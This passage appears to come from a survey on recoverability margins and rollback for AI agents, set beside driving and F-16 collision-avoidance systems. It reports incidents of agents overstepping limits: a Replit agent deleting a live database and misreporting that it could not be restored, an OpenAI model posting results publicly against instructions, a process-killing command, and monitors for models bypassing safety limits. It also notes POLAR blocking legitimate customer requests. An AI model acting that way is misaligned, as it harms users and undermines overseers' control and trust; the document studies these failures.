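*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines the margin function on outcomes, because the previous section's classifier for offensive text would be useless for a shopping agent. "Buy the blue one" is harmless text whether or not the customer can afford it. For an agent that must leave its user enough to live on, the margin is the bank balance minus the monthly cost of living. For a shopping cart, it is the budget minus the total. Both margins are in dollars, so their size has a clear meaning.

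In their shopping test, the budget was $50 and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. Only the total at checkout counted, so a cart's safety value is the amount left under the budget after the best possible removals. In an invented example, a cart contains items for $40, $30, $25, $20, $19, $16, $16 and $14. If the agent removes the five most expensive items, the total falls to $46 and the safety value is +$4. If it removes the $14 item first, its other four removals can lower the total only to $51, so the safety value drops to −$1. The cart is then unrecoverable, although the failure won't be visible until checkout, four removals later.

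Pandya and colleagues trained a safety filter called ReGuard to estimate such values from text. They started from a Llama model with about a billion parameters and used reinforcement learning with the discounted safety equation. Like the latent safety filter for robots, ReGuard checks each proposed action, switches to its own recovery policy when the value is zero or below, and works with different agents.

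They also tested it in a driving simulator, where the model received a written description of the car's position and the obstacles, then chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows how often the car reached its goal safely and how often it crashed or left the road.

| Model | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with the car's exact position and heading | 85.2% | 13.2% |
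| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

ReGuard had been trained in this simulator and the general models had not, so the comparison shows how much such training helps, not how well a newer model would drive with more reasoning time.

ReGuard's estimates were too optimistic. It almost never raised an alarm when the best recovery policy could still have kept the car safe, but it rated as safe 44% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed. The discounted equation is biased in the same direction, although the network's mistakes may also have contributed.

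The shopping results are much weaker evidence. ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, compared with five of eight for the model it was trained from. A difference of two carts could easily be chance, and GPT-4o also kept seven within budget without special training.

### Why refusing can cause the harm

Many guardrails for language models can only block an output, which is safe only if the environment stays safe when the agent does nothing. Blocking works when a user asks for bomb-making instructions, because nothing happens if the model stays silent. But if a car is heading for an obstacle and the model refuses to steer, the car hits the obstacle. Similarly, if a shopping agent refuses to change a cart that is over budget, the cart goes to checkout over budget.

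Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with LlamaGuard, a guardrail that classifies outputs as safe or unsafe. They first retrained LlamaGuard for driving. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action, whereas a real car would have kept moving. LlamaGuard didn't raise the share of runs in which the car reached its goal.

They then gave LlamaGuard a recovery policy to use when it raised an alarm. That policy had reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but it hardly improved LlamaGuard's results. LlamaGuard had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash at the next step, so by the time it raised an alarm, the car was often already in an unrecoverable state. A good recovery policy therefore helps little unless the monitor warns early enough for it to work.

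In a third test, the filter could only give advice. Another language model acted as the driver, and ReGuard issued a warning when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. The share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that responded only to urgent warnings, it rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write its instruction in capitals. Pandya and colleagues had supplied the correct steering action in ReGuard's prompt, so this mainly tests whether its advice could persuade the driver.

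The method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which developers lack for much office work. A new kind of failure also requires new training, as it does with the filters for robots.

### Going back to a recorded point

Rollback means restoring the context, the environment or both to an earlier recorded point. Three systems from 2026 show the main design choices. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues) describes a tool for agents that work on files. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues) presents Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), in which a separate reviewer controls the rollback. *Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues) describes ReTRAIL, which trains a model to use rollback well.

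| | AgentRewind | RIR | ReTRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | context and working files at every decision of the model | context and environment before every action | visited states of a game or simulator, with the history up to each |
| Who decides to go back | the agent | a reviewer, at the agent's request or on a schedule | the agent, or a failure signal |
| How far | to a point the agent chooses | to the latest point that seems free of the problem | to a point the agent chooses |
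| What the agent keeps | a summary of the failed attempt | the goal, facts about the environment, past attempts and the reason for the last failure | a short reflection on the abandoned attempt |

RIR's reviewer uses the same language model as the agent. After each review that lets the agent continue, the reviewer rates the urgency from 0 to 1, which sets the number of steps until the next review. By default, this is eight steps at urgency 0, six at 0.5 and four at 1. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, a selector first narrows down which part of the run caused the problem. It then searches that part for the latest recorded point without the problem, to preserve as much finished work as possible.

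Yu and colleagues also designed RIR's memory to store events from abandoned attempts as history and to leave out the agent's current situation. Suppose an agent in a simulated house finds a key in a drawer, picks it up and later goes back to a point before it opened the drawer. It should remember where the key is, but not that it is holding the key.

ReTRAIL trains one model both to act and to write the reflections. It compares different continuations from the same restored state to determine which actions worked better. It rewards a reflection according to how much further the agent gets on the next attempt. If the abandoned attempt completed two subgoals from the restored state and the next attempt completes three, the reward is 3 − 2 = 1.

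### How much rollback helps

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on MettleBench, their set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. Whenever the agent submits its work, a program returns the first unmet requirement. The run fails if the same requirement blocks five submissions in a row. With GPT-5.4 as the agent's model, rollback raised the share of completed tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. They then tested AgentRewind with one part switched off at a time.

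| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Context, files and memory | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No memory of the failed attempt | 51.2% |

When AgentRewind restored the context but not the files, the agent did worse than with no rollback at all. Its context described the files as they were before the failed attempt, but the real files still contained the changes from that attempt. Restoring both without a memory also hurt performance, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

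One task shows why it matters which recorded point an agent returns to. The agent had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue some files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. A wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite those six. Without rollback, the agent created new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the originals back but lost its repairs each time, and it failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs, changed the setting and met all ten requirements.

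Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had failed without rollback and tried to continue each from its final state. The agent completed 8% of them when it could only go forward and 30% when it could go back, so at least some of these runs were stuck only because the agent could not undo its actions.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. In both tests the agent received feedback when its work was wrong. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on such outside checks to detect a stalled run. In ordinary office work, a mistake that triggers no error message could go unnoticed until long after the agent has finished.

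Yu and colleagues tested RIR on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and questions that require research with tools (GAIA). Its average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than the best competing method's, depending on the language model. In one of the nine comparisons, on GAIA, it did worse than Reflexion, which only adds written feedback. In a separate test on ScienceWorld, reflection alone succeeded in 70.5% of tasks, rollback alone in 69.4%, and the two together in 76.8%.

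Rolling back more often doesn't always improve results. When Yu and colleagues replaced RIR's flexible review schedule with a fixed one, the agent rolled back more often but its success rate fell to 69.0%. They also prove that an ideal controller with more recorded points to choose from can do at least as well as one with fewer. That holds for any choice with more options, and it doesn't show that a real reviewer will choose well.

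Ye and colleagues found that a rewind tool often fails to help a model that hasn't learned to use it. A model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, solved 54.6% of MineSweeper boards without the tool and 51.6% with it. The table shows the success rates of their own 4-billion-parameter model.

| Task | No rewind | Rewind before a fatal mistake only | Up to three attempts, with rewind after a fatal mistake |
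|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | 58.8% | 63.5% | 95.3% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 76.6% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
| ALFWorld | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 56.7% | 62.0% | 71.2% |

The last column requires caution because the agent there can step on a mine in MineSweeper, go back and continue, knowing where the mine is. That is a reasonable way to search for a solution in a simulator. Where a fatal mistake does real damage, the middle column is more relevant, and its gain on MineSweeper is less than five percentage points.

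### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Rollback software can restore only what it has recorded and is able to overwrite, so researchers also classify actions by whether they can be reversed. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to classical planning, where an action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the state before it. Reinforcement learning research made reversibility a matter of degree. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimated from unlabelled experience how likely one state is to come before another. If a vase always appears whole first and broken later, breaking it is probably irreversible. Like the running average in *Learning to Undo*, this estimate depends on what agents happened to do.

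Many actions have no exact inverse but do have an acceptable remedy, such as cancelling a booking for a fee. Computer scientists call this compensation, and Kang and colleagues trace it to work on long database transactions from 1987. Zhai and colleagues combine these ideas into four classes:

- **Read-only:** the action changes nothing, such as opening a file. (They call this class "idempotent", a word that usually means that repeating an action has no further effect.)
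- **Reversible:** another action undoes it exactly, such as deleting a newly created file.
- **Compensable:** another action makes the result acceptable at some cost.
- **Irreversible:** no remedy exists, or it costs too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

The classes help an agent handle users who change their minds halfway through a task. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, goes back to just before it, and repairs what it can. In tests with simulated tools, this achieved about the same quality as starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. However, the published procedure undoes actions from the earliest to the latest, which can fail when later actions depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that created a folder and then put a file in it has to remove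 the file before the folder.

Zhai and colleagues also score each task by the share of available tools that are read-only or reversible. This share is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of how close the agent is to a state it cannot recover from. A task with nine harmless tools and one that sends payments scores 0.9, even if the agent makes a payment at its first step.

POLAR gives each action a graded score before the agent takes it. A person first writes down which tool undoes which, how confident they are in this, and how much the remedy fails to restore. The score is the confidence multiplied by the fraction restored, so a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 5% give 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Irreversible actions and those with effects outside the system score zero. If undoing an action takes several steps, POLAR uses the lowest score among them. It blocks any action that scores below 0.80.

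The score mixes a remedy's chance of working with how much it loses, so 0.81 can mean a remedy that is certain to work but loses 19%, or one that might fail but loses less. Taking the minimum also ignores the number of steps. If each of ten steps independently had an 85% chance of working, all ten would work only about 20% of the time, but the minimum would still be 0.85.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models in three simulated customer-service jobs, and it raised the average task reward in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and job. In airline bookings, it raised the reward for four models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, it lowered the reward for five models by up to 0.24 and often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted. In another airline test, a version that blocked nearly every change raised the reward by 0.087,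 compared with 0.080 for the full method. The gain may therefore come entirely from refusing more often, rather than from the search for a way back.

### When a backup is not enough

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state completely, the agent must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. A backup meets only the first condition.

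Restoring a backup can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, then added an edit by someone else. When they restored the copy saved before the agent's edit, the other person's work disappeared every time. A more careful procedure compared the saved, edited and current versions. It removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file alone when they overlapped. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

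Small differences in circumstances can change whether an action can be undone. In their tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text in a more elaborate editor.

An action's risk also depends on what the agent did earlier. Opening a web page is harmless if the agent has read nothing private, but once it has, the address it requests could carry that data to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. Requiring approval for every change to the environment would have paused 18 of them, and also requiring it for web visits after the agent had read data would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the broader rule would have required approval 1,904 times instead of 1,895. Because the runs were recordings, the study couldn't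 test whether a person would have refused the right requests.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, labelling 203 as having some effect and 115 of these (57%) as irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, he agreed with only 75 of the labels and rated 67 tools as harder to undo than first labelled.

Sending an email shows how much an action's class depends on the failure set. Zhai and colleagues call sending an email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible because the recipient can't unread it. A correction repairs most of the harm if the email gives the wrong date for a sale, but none of it if the email contains another customer's address.

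### An invented example: a file, a database and 4,000 emails

An online shop asks an agent to update its customer records. At 9:00 the agent edits a file that controls how the database stores addresses. At 10:00 it backs up the database and migrates it to the new format. The shop deletes such backups after 24 hours. At 14:00 the agent is due to email 4,000 customers and ask them to confirm their details.

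The edit at 9:00 mistakenly swaps some customers' addresses. The failure set contains two outcomes: a customer receives someone else's address, or the shop loses the correct addresses for good. The shop keeps old versions of the file indefinitely. The table shows the margin just before each step.

| Next step | Steps the agent can still take safely | Hours left if it continues | Hours left if it stops |
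|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00, edit the file | 2 | 5 | no limit |
| 10:00, migrate the database | 1 | 4 | no limit |
| 14:00, send the emails | 0 | 0 | 20 |

At 14:00 the margin depends on what the agent does next. It is zero if the agent sends the emails, because failure is immediate, and 20 hours if the agent stops, because the shop then has until 10:00 the next day to find the error and restore the addresses. If restoring them takes three hours, someone has to start by 7:00, which leaves 17 hours to notice the error.

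The backup also becomes less useful before it expires. If the shop takes 30 orders an hour, restoring the whole database at 14:00 would erase 120 new orders, and restoring it at 7:00 the next morning would erase 630. The shop would do better to copy back only the addresses, except any that customers have since changed themselves.

The easiest protection is to check the data while the margin is still positive. If the error affects one customer in ten, comparing 40 random records with the backup would miss it only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰). Sending only 40 emails at first would limit the damage, but about four customers would probably still receive someone else's address.

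### Why a test environment cannot show whether the harm is reversible

Suppose the shop had first tried the whole job on a copy of its systems, with a dummy mailbox in place of real customers. Rollback would have restored the file, the database and the empty mailbox, and the test would have recorded a complete recovery after all three steps. The test would not have revealed that the real shop cannot recover from the third step, because the test environment did not include the customers.

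The same applies to payments and disclosed data. A test can reset an account balance, but a real refund is a new transaction that may involve fees or need the recipient's cooperation. A test can delete a leaked file from a simulated website, but on a real website somebody may already have copied it. Zhuang and colleagues state that AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. Ye and colleagues warn that restoring a benchmark's state doesn't mean an agent could reverse the consequences of real actions.

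Rollback can make such harm worse. If the shop restores the agent to 13:59 and its memory has no record of the emails, the agent will reach the same step and send another 4,000. AgentRewind avoids repeating actions from before the recorded point because it restores their results from a log instead of running them again. To avoid repeating later actions, it relies on the agent's own summary of the failed attempt. A safer design keeps a permanent list of everything that has left the system, stores it where rollback can't change it, and checks it before every message or payment. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects for this purpose.

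## Records from deployed systems

Records from real use cover the disturbances that actually occurred, including any that testers did not think of, but they often contain too few failures to give a reliable rate. For example, if a road junction has four crashes in five years, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run average is about one to ten crashes per five years. Traffic engineers therefore also study near misses, which are far more common.

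### Time to collision

The usual measure of a near miss is time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed. The car in the first section, 40 m from a wall at 20 m/s, has a time to collision of 2 seconds on both the dry road and the wet one. To be able to stop, it needs a time to collision of at least 1.25 seconds on the dry road and 2.5 seconds on the wet one. It therefore has a comfortable margin on the dry road, but on the wet road a crash is already unavoidable.

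*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) compares the time a vehicle needs to react and brake with the time it has before a critical event. It estimates the time needed from reaction time, closing speed and available braking, and a neural network adjusts this estimate to the situation within fixed limits. The network separately predicts when the critical event would happen. The resulting score, from 0 to 1, rises when a vehicle comes closer to a dangerous interaction or stays near one for longer. It can distinguish a drive with a wide margin from one that avoided contact by a fraction of a second, which a simple crash label cannot do. Like most learned margins for robots, the score has no physical unit.

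Time to collision also doesn't account for escape routes. If another vehicle occupies the next lane, the driver can no longer swerve, but the time to collision with the car ahead stays the same. *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (2023) therefore counts how many of a fixed set of paths avoid a collision. In one example, two of three paths are safe, where the paths are going straight and changing lanes to either side. This count resembles Heim and colleagues' count of viable actions and likewise depends on how the designer divides up the options.

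### From near misses to a crash rate

Extreme-value statistics estimate how often rare events happen from less extreme events of the same kind. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies them to time to collision. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold τ, such as 1.5 seconds, and record every encounter with a shorter time to collision.
2. Reverse the sign of these times, so that more dangerous encounters have higher values and a crash is a value of zero or more.
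3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard formula for the tail of a distribution, to the amounts by which the values exceed the threshold.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the chance that a near miss becomes a crash, then multiply it by the number of near misses in the period.

The chance in step 4 is

P(crash) = (1 + ξτ/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−τ/σ). Suppose a junction has 1,000 near misses a year, τ is 1.5 seconds and σ is 0.3 seconds.

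| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss becomes a crash | Expected crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 17 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 7 |
| −0.1 | 0.10% | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

A small change in ξ can change the estimate from 17 crashes a year to none, although the fitted σ would also change and offset some of the difference. With only 100 near misses to fit the curve, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which may be too large to distinguish neighbouring rows. With 10,000, it falls to about 0.01.

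The method can produce an estimate without any crash records, but checking the estimate requires them. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* cites earlier studies in which extreme-value methods predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models. For the junction with four crashes in five years, predictions of two and eight would both be compatible with the record, so a convincing validation has to combine many junctions. When the near misses come from a traffic simulator, the result also depends on how realistically simulated drivers behave in the last second before a collision.

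A further assumption is that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for drivers who brake a little too late, but less so for those who fall asleep and never brake. The relationship between near misses and crashes may also change when software replaces human drivers, because an automated vehicle that reacts faster could follow other cars more closely without crashing more often. Near misses are therefore better evidence for comparing similar vehicles on similar roads than for predicting the crash rate of a new kind of vehicle.

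### Changing one road user's behaviour

An engineer can also take a recorded drive and calculate what would have happened if someone had behaved differently. In 2023, Zanardi, Censi and colleagues proposed the counterfactual safety margin for automated vehicles, which is the smallest departure from normal behaviour that would have caused a collision. If a cyclist would have had to swerve at least 0.8 m to be hit by a passing automated car, the margin for that encounter is 0.8 m. This is similar to the smallest push that topples a walking robot, but engineers can calculate it from ordinary traffic without creating a dangerous situation.

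*RCG* (2025) changes the behaviour of the driver instead of the other road users. It compares the risk of the actual drive with the risk of an imagined version in which the driver stays in the lane at constant speed. The driver's actions count as safe if the actual drive was less risky, and unsafe if it was riskier. This separates a driver who got out of a dangerous situation from one who created it, even if both came equally close to a crash. *RCG* sets its thresholds so that safe, neutral and unsafe behaviour each make up about a third of the data. The share of unsafe behaviour therefore does not measure how dangerous the roads were.

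### An aircraft that waits until the last recoverable moment

The US Air Force has used a monitor based on the recoverability margin since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. Auto GCAS uses conventional control engineering rather than a learned policy. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), ground collisions are the leading cause of F-16 deaths, partly because hard turns can make pilots lose consciousness. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* includes cases where a pilot flies a working aircraft into an unrecoverable state, where no reaction can prevent the impact, for example inside a canyon with no way out.

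Air Force Magazine explains that the system locates the aircraft on a stored terrain map and draws a profile of the highest ground ahead. It also keeps calculating the path the aircraft would take if it began its recovery immediately. The recovery is always to roll until the wings are level and then pull up at five times the force of gravity (5g). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the system takes over when this path meets the terrain profile, including a safety buffer. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground.

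Hobbs and colleagues also describe the unit of the margin, time available, which is zero when a recovery begun now would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started the recovery when they felt they had to. The designers used the pilots' choices to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If less time is left, an alert pilot would already have acted, so an automatic recovery doesn't count as a nuisance. Air Force Magazine reports that the system in service triggers later, with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left.

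In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, an average of more than 900 feet per second. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At 900 feet per second, the trigger window of 0.25 to 0.8 seconds corresponds to 225 to 720 feet of descent.

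Because the automatic recovery triggers so late, it leaves little room for interference. An account published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, describes earlier tests in which pilots could always override the recovery. When they overrode it for 0.3 seconds, the aircraft lost hundreds of feet of altitude. The requirements listed by Hobbs and colleagues still let the pilot interrupt the manoeuvre, which keeps the pilot in control but gives up some protection.

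### The record of saves and false alarms

*Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because the two pages date from different times. These counts are more believable because the system triggers so late that an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. Some pilots did help with the recovery. The first pilot saved pulled 7g himself and levelled out at 1,680 feet, about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have managed alone.

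The counts do not include flight hours or the number of unnecessary recoveries, so we cannot use them to calculate the rate of saves or false alarms. AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. A count of saves is not enough to confirm this without also knowing how many aircraft hit the ground with the system installed, and why each one did.

Before Auto GCAS, the F-16 had received six different warning systems, and its accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond to the warnings, which often came so early that other pilots ignored them or switched them off. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked its requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions", in that order. Edwards Air Force Base reports that engineers had been adjusting the predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers since 2010,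 both to extend protection and to reduce nuisance activations.

### Why one known manoeuvre is enough

Auto GCAS can wait so long because engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls, and the terrain doesn't move. The system needs to predict only one path, a few seconds ahead, and engineers can test that manoeuvre thoroughly beforehand. When a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets, the outcome is harder to predict and to test in advance.

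Because the system relies on a single manoeuvre, the set of states it treats as recoverable is also smaller than the viability kernel. In some states the aircraft would hit the ground in a wings-level pull at 5g but avoid it with a harder pull or a turn. The system measures the distance to the limit of its own recovery policy, and the first save shows that a pilot could do better.

Other situations need more manoeuvres. The version for avoiding collisions between aircraft chooses from nine manoeuvres and exchanges data with the other aircraft, because both are moving. Air Force Magazine notes that a heavily loaded C-130 transport might have to turn away from a mountain that it cannot climb over. Older F-16s also needed new hardware because they had analogue flight computers. Taiwan's air force expects to finish fitting its F-16V fleet only by 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision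 avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

Auto GCAS also has to stay off during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Taiwan lost an F-16V in January 2026, and its air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash. If the failure affected the navigation data, Auto GCAS might not have helped. A monitor that shares sensors or computers with the agent can fail when the agent does.

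### How often software agents take irreversible actions

Software agents have no equivalent of the terrain map, but developers can examine what their agents do in use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from customers of its language model Claude. Only 0.8% of the actions (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

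Claude judged each call separately, with the instructions and conversation up to that point as context. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible, but for privacy reasons could not read the underlying customer data. The reported share is so small that even rare mistakes matter. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would account for half of the reported figure.

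This result need not conflict with that of Waghmare and Sufi, who labelled 57% of the tools that have some effect as irreversible. They counted each tool once, while Anthropic counted each use, and an agent might edit files 200 times and send one email. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, and Anthropic notes that jobs with many repeated edits are overrepresented.

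The share of runs with an irreversible action could be much higher than 0.8%. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one such action. These actions probably cluster in certain jobs, which would lower that share. Anthropic could not link the calls into complete runs, so it could not measure the actual share.

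Looking at calls one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several steps. In the invented shop example, the database migration could be undone until the backup expired. Anthropic also couldn't reliably tell real actions from tests, so some apparently irreversible actions may have had no real effect. Most irreversible actions are probably harmless anyway; for example, most emails to customers are supposed to be sent. The 0.8% therefore measures how often agents take actions that couldn't be undone if they were wrong.

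### What people could and could not restore

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent told its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, that a rollback could not restore the data, but the rollback worked. An agent's own estimate of whether its action is reversible can therefore be wrong, and a user who believed this one might have given up on data that still existed.

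OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where the operator could undo the action but not its effects. During an internal test, a model found a faster way to train a small language model, the goal of a public contest. OpenAI had told the model to report its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the model also posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. One of these came from another company's AI model, which had read the post and built on it.

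The same account describes a near miss in which a model, after its commands kept hanging, issued one that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out, so nothing changed, and OpenAI counts this among its low-severity incidents. How much damage the command could have done depends on what was running. A file search is easy to restart, but a long calculation would have lost its unsaved work. A record that included only completed damage would omit this event.

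### Detection delay

An operator can repair a mistake only if

detection delay + repair time < time until the damage becomes permanent.

In the invented shop example, the damage became permanent when the backup expired. The damage from the GitHub post became permanent when the first contestant read it. The post was closed quickly, but a contestant had already read it by then.

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September. An ordinary 30-day backup from June would have expired by August, so any change made in June could have become permanent before anyone looked for it. Restoring a backup also cannot undo the reading of private data.

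Detection also depends on how often people check. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The median was around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If a user looks only when the agent stops, a mistake in the first minute of such a stretch can cause further damage for at least 44 minutes before the user sees it.

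More experienced users approve fewer actions individually. New users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That works for mistakes that can still be repaired when the user notices them, but an action such as sending an email needs to be checked beforehand.

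### Monitoring the whole sequence

OpenAI reports that approving actions one at a time was not enough for models that work for hours or days, because individually acceptable steps can add up to a result that nobody would approve. After several incidents, it paused internal use of one such model and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

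This could shorten the detection delay from hours to minutes. But the monitor checks for forbidden behaviour and doesn't estimate how close the agent is to an unrecoverable state. An agent could follow every instruction and still delete the only copy of a file by mistake. Pausing, like refusing, can also cause harm, for example halfway through a transfer between two live databases.

OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. With the new safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. Because the situations came from known incidents, the test also provides little evidence about new kinds of mistake.

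As well as adding a monitor, OpenAI trained its models to remember instructions, because it had found that they became worse at this during long runs. The training kept the models within their instructions for longer, so any improvement after internal use resumed could have come from the training, the monitor or both. The first safeguards were deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. The designers of Auto GCAS prioritized avoiding such interruptions over preventing collisions from the start.

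### Runs that nobody counts

OpenAI observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the first several weeks after it restored access. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs, which OpenAI does not publish. By the bound for trials without a failure, 300 independent runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, and 30,000 runs with a rate of up to 0.01%.

The same problem affects the other incidents. Public reports rarely include the number of jobs that went well, so they can show that a kind of failure is possible but not how common it is. For example, a deleted database would be alarming if it happened once in a thousand similar jobs, but once in a hundred million would be a remarkably good record.

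Published incidents are also an unrepresentative sample, because someone has to notice the damage, trace it to an agent and decide to make it public. A missing database is easy to notice, but a few wrong addresses among thousands may never be noticed. Companies may prefer to report mistakes they have already fixed, which would make recovery look easier than it is, while journalists may prefer the most dramatic losses. Near misses are even easier to overlook, because a destructive command that times out leaves nothing to repair.

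Auto GCAS has to record data about every automatic recovery, including those that turn out to be unnecessary. A similar log for software agents could record each intervention, the time between the mistake and its discovery, and whether the repair worked. Developers could use this log and the total number of runs to estimate how often their agents come close to permanent damage, without waiting for the damage to happen.

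## Where the margin cannot be defined

Every margin described so far depends on a list of failures, a way to describe states, a known means of recovery and a fixed boundary. These conditions hold fairly well for a diving F-16, but none of them may hold for an assistant that reads someone's email, books their travel and runs programs on their computer. The assistant works in an open-ended environment, where nobody has specified all the tasks or possible consequences in advance.

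### Failures that nobody listed

Suppose the owner of such an assistant lists three failures: a leaked password, a payment above $500, and the deletion of a file that has no backup. The assistant then cancels an appointment that looks like a duplicate but is the owner's only hospital appointment in six months. The calculated margin stays large because appointments aren't on the list. The owner can add them, but the margin still won't account for any other failure the owner has left out.

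One response is to restrict the operating conditions until the list is nearly complete. Auto GCAS stays off during landing and refuelling, and the assurance claimed for the robot monitor TAIL-Safe covers only objects within 5 cm of their usual position. POLAR, by Kang and colleagues, similarly restricts software agents to changes that have an acceptable remedy. It needs new hand-written descriptions for each new set of tools.

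In tests of POLAR, restricting agents hurt the better ones most. In airline bookings, POLAR raised the average reward of a small Llama model from 0.29 to 0.47 but lowered that of Qwen3.5-27B, the best agent there, from 0.66 to 0.54. Qwen3.5-27B also did worse with POLAR in the other two jobs. Kang and colleagues warn against reading too much into this pattern, because an agent's original score is also used to calculate its gain. But the pattern is plausible, since an agent that makes few mistakes gains little when a system blocks them and can lose a lot when the system blocks its good actions.

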